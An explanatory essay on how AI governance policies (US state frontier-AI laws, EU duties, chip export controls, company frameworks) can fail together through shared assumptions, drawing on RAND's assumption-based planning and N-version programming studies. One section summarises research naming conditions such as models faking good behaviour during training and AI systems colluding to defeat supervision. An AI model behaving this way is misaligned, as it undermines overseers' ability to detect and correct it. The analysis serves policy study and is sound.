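# Shared assumptions that could make AI governance strategies fail together

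## The policies in use and the assumptions behind a plan

AI governance covers the laws, company commitments and government programmes that aim to limit harm from artificial intelligence. By late 2026, developers were testing their own models for dangerous abilities, three American states had passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans, the European Union had its own rules, and the US government restricted who could buy the most advanced chips. All these policies, along with those only proposed, make up a portfolio. The size of the portfolio is a poor guide to how much protection it gives, because policies that depend on the same assumption can fail together.

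### Models, compute and weights

An AI model is a computer program that learns a task from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules a programmer wrote. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, long lists of numbers that set how strongly one part of the program affects another. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers using examples, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

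Training an AI model takes computing power, or compute. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. Training the largest models has taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Because that level changes, lawmakers who want a fixed threshold use compute as a proxy, and all three state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Only a handful of models exceed it today, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, most models that legally count as "frontier" will probably be some way behind the best.

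Developers also differ in what they do with the weights. Some keep them on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so they can watch for misuse, refuse a request or close an account. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download, run and alter these open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. It adds that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily and that nobody can take a release back.

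### The portfolio in late 2026

AI companies wrote some of the policies in use themselves. In a frontier safety framework, a developer sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models, often through if-then commitments to add a certain safeguard if a test shows a certain ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) counts twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. These frameworks are still mostly voluntary. At the White House in September 2026, AI executives also signed voluntary commitments on internal evaluations, outside audits and board oversight, which TechRadar describes in *Yes, we will make that change*.

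The frameworks depend on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it, for instance by mounting a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run these tests. The institute's American counterpart is CAISI, a Commerce Department unit that has a part in the Trump administration's scheme for testing frontier systems before deployment, as CNA reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

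A further step is vetted access, in which a developer gives its most dangerous capabilities only to customers it has checked. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), an Illinois legislator cited a related step by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which withheld its Mythos model from the public as too powerful a cyberweapon.

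That legislator was arguing for one of the three state disclosure laws, which are California's SB 53 (September 2025), New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) and Illinois's SB 315 (July 2026). All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the authorities of serious incidents. Illinois also requires a yearly independent third-party audit. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the laws concern catastrophes, which California and Illinois define as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the Illinois duties, including the audit, do not take effect until 1 January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*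 (2026).

Disclosure laws are partly a way to get information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a means of producing evidence for later policy. It describes a law under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the grounds for it, while public bodies gain the power to check. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

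The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most capable models. The heavier duties apply above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the American figure, so the EU threshold covers more models. Both figures are compute thresholds, meaning that a duty begins once training compute passes a set number, regardless of what the finished model can do.

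Chip export controls act at an earlier stage. The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has licensed some. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that month against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Researchers and campaigners have also proposed treaties, none of them in force, under which states would limit the training of the most capable models or inspect it jointly.

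Resilience measures are for when prevention has failed or was never possible. They include screening orders for synthetic DNA, keeping offline backups of important computer systems and rehearsing the response to an attack. The Singapore Consensus added societal resilience as a fourth pillar of its research agenda in 2026, on the grounds that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

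Companies, state legislatures, the EU and several arms of the US government each adopted their own policies without a shared plan, often because others had not acted. The Illinois bill's Senate sponsor said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act." Some of these actors are working against each other. The federal government runs CAISI, but a December 2025 executive order also told the US attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast recounts in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

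But the three state laws, though adopted separately, were not all written independently. Illinois modeled its law on California's. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold had already appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, then wrote a voluntary governance framework to match the three laws. Copying has good reasons behind it, since developers can comply more easily with three similar laws than with three different ones, but it also carries over the assumptions behind the original rule.

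### Assumption-based planning

The US Army had a related problem around 1990. In an exercise called Army 21, its planners were trying to look 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which are of little use that far ahead. Then the Soviet Union collapsed, and even short-range plans became uncertain. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research institute, developed a different method for the Army. It starts with an existing plan and works back to its assumptions.

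*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as a claim about the future on which an organisation's current plans or operations rest. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the claim is true, because people will argue that their judgements are facts, and the judgements that a whole organisation treats as facts are the most likely to upset its plans.

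Any plan has many assumptions, and most of them are harmless. Under RAND's 1993 test, an assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly were it false. The Army's draft doctrine assumed that the Army would fight alongside foreign forces. If it did not, it would operate much as before, so the assumption was unimportant by this test, even though the Army had spent a great deal of money preparing for it. The doctrine also assumed that American long-range weapons would work against the enemy, and without that it was in serious trouble. Dewar's 2002 book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing", which is the better word. An assumption is load-bearing if the policy would lose most of its effect were the assumption false.

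An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event would make it false within the period that the plan covers. The definition needs that limit because any assumption could fail given unlimited time. An Illinois law whose main duties begin in 2028 depends on what the world is like in 2028 and after, so it is not enough for its assumptions to hold today. The event does not have to be likely. For decades the Army's plans assumed a heavy American presence in Europe. That presence could have ended because an enemy overran the continent, because the Europeans asked the troops to leave or because American voters wanted them home. Instead, the Soviet threat disappeared and removed the need for it, which few planners would have ranked as the most likely cause.

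Assumptions differ from aims and forecasts. An aim is what the plan tries to bring about, such as keeping biological weapons away from novices. An assumption is something the planner counts on along the way, such as that a test will show whether a model could help a novice build such a weapon. A forecast states what somebody believes will happen, whereas planners can assume things they do not believe, perhaps because a superior told them to. The Army's planners, for example, had to assume that NATO would still exist in 15 or 20 years. Calling an assumption vulnerable means only that it could fail. The RAND group asked its experts what *could* happen, and warned that analysts keep slipping back into saying what will.

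### The five steps, applied to a dinner

Dewar illustrates the method with a plan for dinner for two on a restaurant's patio on Friday night.

The planner first identifies the assumptions behind the dinner, which are that both people are free, the patio has a table, the evening is dry, the car starts and the guest likes seafood. Next the planner picks out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. The dinner can't happen without the guest, so the assumption that the guest is free is certainly load-bearing. It is very vulnerable for a first date but hardly at all for a spouse's birthday. The assumption that the guest likes seafood is harder to handle, because the host may never notice having made it.

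The third step is to set signposts, which are observable events or measurements that show whether an assumption is holding. For example, a Friday morning forecast of rain that evening is a signpost. A good signpost is hard to misread and, if there is an opponent, hard to fake.

The last two steps are shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which protect the planner if it fails anyway. If the car has been giving trouble, taking it to the garage is shaping, and asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow theirs on Friday is hedging. Hedging takes more thought because the planner has to imagine that the assumption has already failed and plan again from there. Signposts, shaping and hedging all depend on the first two steps, but planners can do these three in any order.

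Even this small plan has linked assumptions, since a single storm could both soak the patio and block the road. In a more serious example from the RAND group, signs in 1985 that the Soviet Union was about to break up would have weakened assumptions behind nuclear deterrence, military basing, the containment of Soviet power and the future of NATO, all at once.

### From one plan to a portfolio

There is little evidence on how well the method works. Dewar and colleagues wrote that nothing in the short term could prove a planning method, so they relied on whether planners found theirs useful. The successes that Dewar reports are anecdotes. In one, his team pointed out to a manufacturer in late 2000 that its plans seemed to assume endless economic growth, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. The method does seem to reliably identify unstated assumptions. In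 the Army's draft doctrine, the RAND team found 15 stated assumptions and 8 unstated ones, and among the examples it printed, only the unstated ones were arguably important.

That work was easier in one respect than the same exercise for AI policy, because the RAND team could ask the doctrine's drafters what they had assumed. The AI portfolio has many authors and no such drafting team, so an analyst has to infer its assumptions from the choices those authors made. RAND advised looking at real choices and ignoring declarations of quality. An army's preference for attack over defence must rest on some belief about the battlefield, while a promise of excellent soldiers need not rest on any particular belief. A legislature that ties legal duties to training compute has made a real choice, which assumes that regulators can identify the models that matter by the amount of computing used to train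 them.

Seven assumptions account for much of what the AI portfolio needs to be true:

1. Tests reveal a model's dangerous capabilities in time for someone to act.
2. Developers cooperate with governments and disclose what they know.
3. Regulators can see the frontier, meaning that they can tell who is building the most capable models.
4. Dangerous capabilities spread slowly from the first developer that has them to everyone else.
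5. The United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips.
6. Behind the harm stands a human wrongdoer, whom a policy can deter, screen out or cut off.
7. Governments have the staff, money, expertise and access to carry the policies out.

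## Independent and correlated failure

Several policies in the AI portfolio may rely on the same one of these seven assumptions. How much damage this does depends on how the policies' failures are related. Two policies fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the other's chance of failing. Their failures are correlated if they fail together more often than they would if they were independent.

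### Three policies and one assumption

Suppose three policies aim to keep a dangerous AI capability away from people who would misuse it, and any one of them is enough to prevent the misuse if it works. Each has a 0.2 chance of failing (the figures in this example are invented). If the policies fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1 in 100.

Now suppose that all three policies rest on one assumption, that it has a 0.15 chance of being false, and that all three fail if it is. To keep the comparison fair, each policy still fails with probability 0.2 overall. The false assumption accounts for 0.15 of that, so each policy needs some further chance *q* of failing when the assumption is true, where 0.15 + 0.85*q* = 0.2. That makes *q* about 0.059, and the chance that all three policies fail becomes

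0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 0.150.

Taken one at a time, the policies are exactly as reliable as before, yet the harm is now almost 19 times as likely.

Adding a fourth policy that rests on the same assumption, again with a 0.2 chance of failing, barely reduces the chance that all the policies fail, from 0.1502 to 0.1500. If the policies were independent, the fourth would reduce it from 0.008 to 0.0016. However many policies a government adds on the same assumption, the chance of total failure stays at 0.15 or above. But a fourth policy that doesn't need the assumption cuts it to 0.075, even though that policy fails half the time and is less reliable than the other three.

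In the example, every policy fails if the shared assumption is false, but in practice a policy may keep some of its effect. If each policy still had a one-in-five chance of working when the assumption was false, all three would fail with probability 0.078, nearly ten times the independent figure. A fourth policy based on the same assumption would now reduce that probability slightly, to 0.062.

### The beta factor

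Engineers who build redundant safety equipment have a standard measure for this problem, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. In the example, β is 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75. The beta-factor model assumes that the common cause disables every component at once, so if each fails with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is at least β*p*.

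The table keeps each policy's chance of failing at 0.2 and changes only β.

| β | All of three policies fail | All of four policies fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| 0.30 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| 0.75 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Engineers mostly use the β values near the top of this table. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values between 0.5 and 10 percent depending on the equipment, and an older checklist stops at 30 percent. Even a β of 10 percent more than triples the chance that three policies all fail. Equipment gets a low value on these checklists when its designers have separated the components, varied their design and trained the people who run them. Nobody designed the AI portfolio as a whole, so we have no reason to expect its policies to do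 as well. The 0.75 here is only an illustration, however.

### Redundant policies and chains

The policies so far have been redundant, meaning that any one of them would be enough. Other safeguards form a chain, in which every step has to work. For example, an if-then commitment works only if a test detects the dangerous ability and the developer then adds the promised safeguard. If each step fails independently with probability 0.2, both succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the commitment fails with probability 0.36. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the commitment fails with probability 0.2. Correlation lowers the risk in a chain because a step that fails only when another has already failed doesn't make the commitment more likely to fail.

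Real portfolios mix the two arrangements. A single policy is usually a chain of steps, and several policies may be redundant with each other. Suppose either of two policies could prevent the harm on its own, and each needs a test to work and an official to act on the result, again with a 0.2 chance of failure at every step. With separate tests and separate officials, both policies fail with probability 0.36 × 0.36, or about 0.13. If they rely on the same test but separate officials, the probability rises to about 0.23. An analyst therefore has to work out how policies fit together before deciding whether a shared assumption is a problem.

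### Programs written separately

We might expect AI policies written by different governments and companies to contain different mistakes, as software engineers once expected of programs written by different programmers. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all on the same input and takes the majority answer. The method gets its full benefit only if the programs fail on different inputs.

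The best-known test of this idea is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it counted as finished. All 27 programs then ran on the same million cases.

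The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, and eight failed together on two cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the programs had failed independently, about a tenth of the observed number.

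Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes give different results in a computer's rounded arithmetic. Students at both universities made these shared mistakes, and so did the most experienced real-time programmer in the group. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which researchers had already debugged in an earlier experiment. They considered two other explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or testing may catch individual slips but miss misconceptions that many people hold.

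The experiment used only students, short programs and a single problem, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment so strongly that Knight and Leveson published a defence, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method's reliability might be lower than the theory predicted, not that the method was useless.

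Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Five coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, worked from the original specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 test cases. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which the specification required. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

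Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. That drop somewhat overstates the benefit, because one very bad program produced more than half of all the individual failures and two better partners could outvote it. The failures that many programs shared were much harder to remove. When programs and groups are each ranked by number of failures, the program at the 95th percentile failed on 429 inputs and the group at the 95th percentile failed on 419. As in the policy example, shared failures set a floor, because voting removes only the failures that programs have separately.

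*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result across 224 problems and twelve models. Groups of five programs solved 91 percent of the problems, compared with 88 percent for single programs. This was less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and groups built from a single model achieved less than 30 percent of that expected gain. Mixing models helped much more than mixing programming languages or changing the instructions. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that neither of the 2026 studies had been through peer review by July, but their results agree with each other and with the older result.

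None of these numbers carries over from programs to laws, but separate authorship is weak evidence of independence in both. The students failed together without talking to each other, because they met the same difficulties with similar training. Legislators do talk to each other, and sometimes copy each other's laws. Ghanem adds a newer source of correlated failure, in which two legally and financially separate organisations can have the same blind spots because both use the same AI model for their checks.

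### Seven alignment techniques

AI developers also rely on redundancy in their own safety work. They call it defence in depth, which means using several protections so that safety survives if some fail. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind appeal to this idea. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion when the failures are independent, but 0.1 when the techniques always fail together.

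To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods meant to stop AI systems from causing harm, mostly by shaping how they behave. They asked whether each technique could fail under seven conditions. One is that developers will not spend more money or accept worse performance for the sake of safety. Three more are that capabilities jump suddenly or become very advanced, that models learn early in training to fake good behaviour, and that AI systems collude. The last three are that narrow training (on insecure code, for instance) makes a model misbehave much more widely, that judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it, and that good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

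Three of the techniques share almost all of these weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a second AI system does the rating. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. All three could fail under the same five conditions, and the two that use AI supervisors are also exposed to collusion. The three techniques need few extra resources because they fit the standard way of training a model, and Dung and Mai locate most of the shared weaknesses in that same procedure.

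The other techniques differ more. Debate has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. This could expose a deceptive model but would fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering changes a model's internal patterns directly, so collusion does not affect it, but a model that became deceptive early might evade it. Together, the two would cover most of the seven conditions, if anyone can make debate work in a leading model. Poor generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without acting. Developers may well be unwilling to pay for it because it would probably be less capable than its rivals.

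These are two researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory, and they are not based on experiments. They record whether a condition could defeat a technique but not how likely the condition is, so they can't be used to calculate a β. The paper also leaves out governance, monitoring and safety evaluations, which it describes as promising additions because they work so differently from training methods. That may be right, but a policy that works differently from a training method can still have a great deal in common with other policies.

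### Arguing from mechanisms

Ghanem writes the chance that two checks both fail as the product of their separate chances plus a covariance, which is zero if the failures are independent and positive if they tend to coincide. For any two of the three policies in the example, the product is 0.04 and the covariance is 0.113, so the chance that both fail is 0.153. Software researchers can measure the covariance by running the programs, and investors can estimate it from years of daily share prices. AI policies have no such history, because most are only a few years old, some have yet to take effect, and the laws are aimed at catastrophes too rare to produce a countable series of failures.

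More time would not entirely solve this. Programs are far easier to test than laws, yet Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. They also reject simply assuming independence, because the informal arguments for it are too weak.

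The remaining option is to argue from mechanisms, as safety engineers often do. Rausand and Lundteigen split a common cause into a root cause, which is the basic thing that goes wrong, and a coupling factor, which is the property that exposes several components to it, such as a shared design, staff or location. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The vibration was the root cause, and the coupling factor was whatever made all three parts sensitive to it.

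The same analysis applies to policies. The three state AI laws share a compute threshold, which is a coupling factor. A possible root cause is a training method that produces a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, because that model would fall outside all three laws. A critic can question whether such a method will appear, or show that one of the laws would cover the model some other way. A bare claim that two policies are "70 percent correlated" can't be checked this way because it doesn't include a coupling factor or a root cause.

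But the method covers only the causes that analysts think of, which is why engineers often add a β for the causes they haven't identified. It is also better for showing that policies could fail together than for estimating how often they would. For any real assumption, a figure like the example's 0.15 would be a judgement, so analysts do better to try a range of values, if necessary across many simulated futures, than to defend one. Some failures are also deliberate. A person trying to get round several safeguards will look for a weakness they share, so policies with a common flaw may fail together more often than accidents alone would suggest.

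### When the shared assumption is true

In the example, sharing an assumption does no harm if the assumption is true. All three policies then fail with probability 0.059³, or about 0.0002, which is far lower than the 0.008 for the independent portfolio.

Governments have to choose their policies before they know whether the shared assumption will hold, and they need to be very sure of it before sharing it stops mattering. Suppose the assumption had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, and the policies' chances of failing for other reasons stayed the same. All three would then fail together with probability 0.0012, and the false assumption would still cause about five-sixths of those failures. Sharing an assumption is harmless only if it is less likely to fail than all the policies are to fail together for unrelated reasons. Each redundant policy a government adds makes that coincidence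 less likely, so a larger set of policies needs an assumption that is more likely to be true.

The objection is right that the effort could instead go toward keeping the assumption true. If a shaping action cut the chance of the assumption being false from 0.15 to 0.05, the three policies would all fail with probability 0.050, compared with 0.075 after adding an independent policy that works half the time. A single assumption is also easier to monitor than several. But shaping requires someone who can influence the assumption. Where nobody can, adding the independent policy is the better choice, even if it takes a lot of effort.

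## Which policies depend on which assumptions

Policies rarely list the assumptions they depend on, so analysts have to infer them from the text. In November 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji et al., 2025), which examines which assumptions five American proposals for governing AI share.

### Five proposals

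The proposals came from very different places:

- OpenAI's October 2023 account of how it manages the risks of its own models
- *Zero Trust AI Governance*, by the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups (August 2023)
- *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 scholars (2023)
- SB-1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024
- a short framework on extreme risks that four US senators published in April 2024

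For each proposal, the researchers wrote down why it would govern AI, what it would govern, who would do the governing and how, then looked at how the answers fitted together. For example, a proposal that has auditors check models needs auditors who can do the work, and one that relies on incident reports needs a consistent way of reporting incidents. They counted an assumption as shared if at least two proposals made it.

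| Assumption | Proposals that share it |
|---|---|
| Companies' disclosures about AI development are useful | 5 of 5 |
| Safety and risk-management frameworks or standards are necessary | 5 of 5 |
| Developers, users and governments need to share information | 5 of 5 |
| Government has the talent and capacity for technical tasks | 4 of 5 |
| Outside auditors exist and have the capacity and access to audit AI systems | 4 of 5 |
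| Developers can turn high-level guidance into practice | 4 of 5 |
| Someone can identify and track risks before they cause harm | 4 of 5 |
| Incident reporting frameworks are necessary | 3 of 5 |
| Preventing the leak or theft of models is effective | 3 of 5 |

The proposals agreed much less about techniques for reducing the risk than about the people and institutions they would need. Watermarking AI output, tracing a harm back to the AI that caused it, and monitoring who uses large amounts of compute each appeared in only two or three proposals.

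Narayanan and colleagues treat shared assumptions mainly as an opportunity. A government that trains more technical staff or builds better channels for sharing information makes several proposals easier to carry out, whichever one it eventually chooses. They also say that a false shared assumption could undermine entire governance frameworks.

They also warn that policymakers who give the same auditors or experts work under several policies may overburden them. There might be enough auditors for any one law but not for four. In the worked example, the chance that the shared assumption was false did not depend on how many policies relied on it. But when the assumption is that someone has enough capacity, each new policy can make it more likely to be false.

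The study is limited to proposals from 2023 and 2024, all with an American focus. One was a bill that was vetoed, and the researchers finished their draft before California proposed SB 53, which later became law. They left the links between assumptions for later work, although an appendix gives the example that believing government should oversee AI is of little use unless government has the resources to do it.

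The most serious limit of CSET's tables is that a blank cell means only that a proposal did not address an assumption, and a proposal can depend heavily on an assumption it never mentions. In RAND's review of Army doctrine, the assumptions that mattered were the unstated ones. Four of the seven assumptions behind the AI portfolio have a rough counterpart in CSET's lists, since compute thresholds are a way of seeing the frontier. The lists have no counterpart for the assumptions that capabilities spread slowly, that the chip supply is controlled, and that the wrongdoer is human.

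### The policies adopted so far

The next table covers policies adopted by late 2026, plus a proposed treaty. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, and most of the Illinois duties begin a year later. Each cell shows whether the policy would lose most of its effect if the assumption were false. "Partly" means that the policy would lose a substantial part of its effect but keep the rest. "Cooperation" includes keeping voluntary commitments and telling the government what it needs to know.

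| Policy | Informative tests | Cooperation | Visible frontier | Slow spread | Chip control | Human wrongdoer | Capable governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Government testing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| State disclosure laws | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| EU duties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
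| Chip export controls | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Compute thresholds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Vetted access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Treaty limiting training | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| **Total "yes"** | **4** | **6** | **4** | **2** | **1** | **1** | **5** |

Every code is a judgement, and another reader could reasonably disagree with several. The rows for the state laws and the EU are based on the wording of the law. The other rows are less certain because they are based on how the policy works. The treaty row covers only the basic idea of limiting or jointly inspecting the training of the most capable models.

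### Cooperation and capable governments

Six of the eight policies need developers to cooperate. Company frameworks and vetted access are voluntary, so a developer can weaken or drop them. American government testing is largely voluntary too. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the federal framework for cybersecurity evaluations as voluntary, and the bills in Congress that would require evaluation before deployment have not passed.

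The state laws are compulsory, but they still depend on developers, who hold the information. Under California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), a large developer writes its own safety framework. It chooses the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, assesses its models against them and publishes a summary of the results. It may redact trade secrets and security-related material if it describes the redactions and keeps the full version for five years.

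SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It caps the penalty at $1 million per violation (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025), which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. New York's amended RAISE Act also sets a cap of $1 million for a first violation, but raises it to $3 million for later ones (New York State Senate, 2026).

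The information can also come from employees and auditors. California protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives outside auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted ones. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The employee protections and audits make the laws less dependent on cooperation, though probably not enough to change the "yes".

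The EU's duties have the same weakness, because each relies on the provider to act first. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists these duties as notifying the Commission, assessing and mitigating risk, and reporting incidents.

A compute threshold depends on the developer's cooperation because the developer counts the operations. Two proposals in the CSET study would have provided an independent check. SB-1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to assess whether customers were training models that the bill covered, and the senators' framework would have required buyers and sellers of compute to report to an oversight body. SB 53 includes neither requirement.

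Five policies depend on capable governments, the next most common requirement. Government testing needs people who can test a frontier model, and a treaty would need inspectors. Export controls need officials who can judge licence applications and notice new ways round the rules, such as renting restricted chips abroad.

The "yes" is less obvious for the state laws, because anybody can read a published framework. But California's legislature noted that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The law adds a legal requirement and a confidential channel for reporting to the state, and both need a working government. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties. Incident reports and summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models are exempt from public-records law, so the public can't step in if the office that receives them can't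 understand them.

New York has done the most to make this assumption true. Its law creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, charges the largest developers for the office's costs, and lets the office add reporting requirements. The European Commission has to exercise more judgement. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a harmonised standard has to show that it complies in some other adequate way. The Commission then has to assess whether it does.

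### Tests and a visible frontier

Four policies, including if-then commitments, customer vetting and government testing programmes, depend on tests that reveal dangerous capabilities. Under an if-then commitment, a company adds a safeguard only when a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability. A developer that vets its customers needs tests to know which capabilities to withhold from those it hasn't approved. A government testing programme is of little use if its tests are uninformative.

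Article 55 of the EU AI Act also depends on evaluations finding the risks that need mitigating. It applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most capable models and could affect public safety or society as a whole. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* gives the wording, which requires providers to evaluate the model, test it adversarially to identify such risks, and mitigate them. If the evaluation misses a risk, the provider has no reason to mitigate it.

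The state laws also rely on developers' assessments, but they are marked "partly" because their incident reports and whistleblower protections don't depend on any test, though incident reports come after something has gone wrong.

The assumption also includes the condition "in time". EU duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, and the definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they are placed on the market (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). California requires a report on a new model before or at deployment. It also covers some earlier risk, because large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

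Part of the appeal of compute thresholds and export controls is that they require no capability tests. But a threshold depends on a visible frontier, because its purpose is to pick out the models that matter. The state laws and the EU's duties also depend on this, because a threshold determines whom they cover. If training compute stopped matching capability, the duties would fall on the wrong models. A treaty needs visibility because states cannot limit or inspect a training run they don't know about.

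The lawmakers expected their definitions to change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, though it cannot make the change itself. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The European Commission can amend its own criteria, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, and will publish a list of the models it considers to carry systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model is an exception.

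The totals count some policies twice. A compute threshold is part of the state laws and the EU's duties, and has its own row only because so much depends on it. Without that row, three of the seven remaining policies need a visible frontier and five need cooperation. Company frameworks and the state laws are also partly the same safeguard, because California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework.

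### Slow spread, chips and a human wrongdoer

Vetted access and compute thresholds are the only policies that would lose most of their effect if dangerous capabilities spread quickly. If one developer turned a customer away, the customer could soon get the same capability elsewhere. Models trained with less compute than the threshold would also soon catch up with those above it.

But every policy depends at least partly on slow spread, so fast spread would weaken them all at once, though it would make few of them useless. Company safeguards would still help if the danger came from the company's own model, and defenders could still learn what to expect from government tests. The EU's lower threshold would cover some of the models that followed. Export controls would still limit how many copies of a model a rival could run, and a treaty could still prevent further advances. If each "partly"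 counts as half a "yes", slow spread scores 5, the same as tests and just above a visible frontier at 4.5.

Only export controls make it essential that America and its allies control the chip supply. A treaty depends on this partly, because one that included China might work if the signatories together controlled the supply, even if America and its allies could not control it alone.

The assumption that a person intends the harm is essential only to vetted access, since checking customers doesn't prevent harm that no customer intended. Company frameworks are rated "partly" because some of their safeguards stop people from misusing a model, while others deal with the model's own behaviour. Export controls are also rated "partly" because they keep chips from a hostile government but don't stop a domestic company from losing control of a model.

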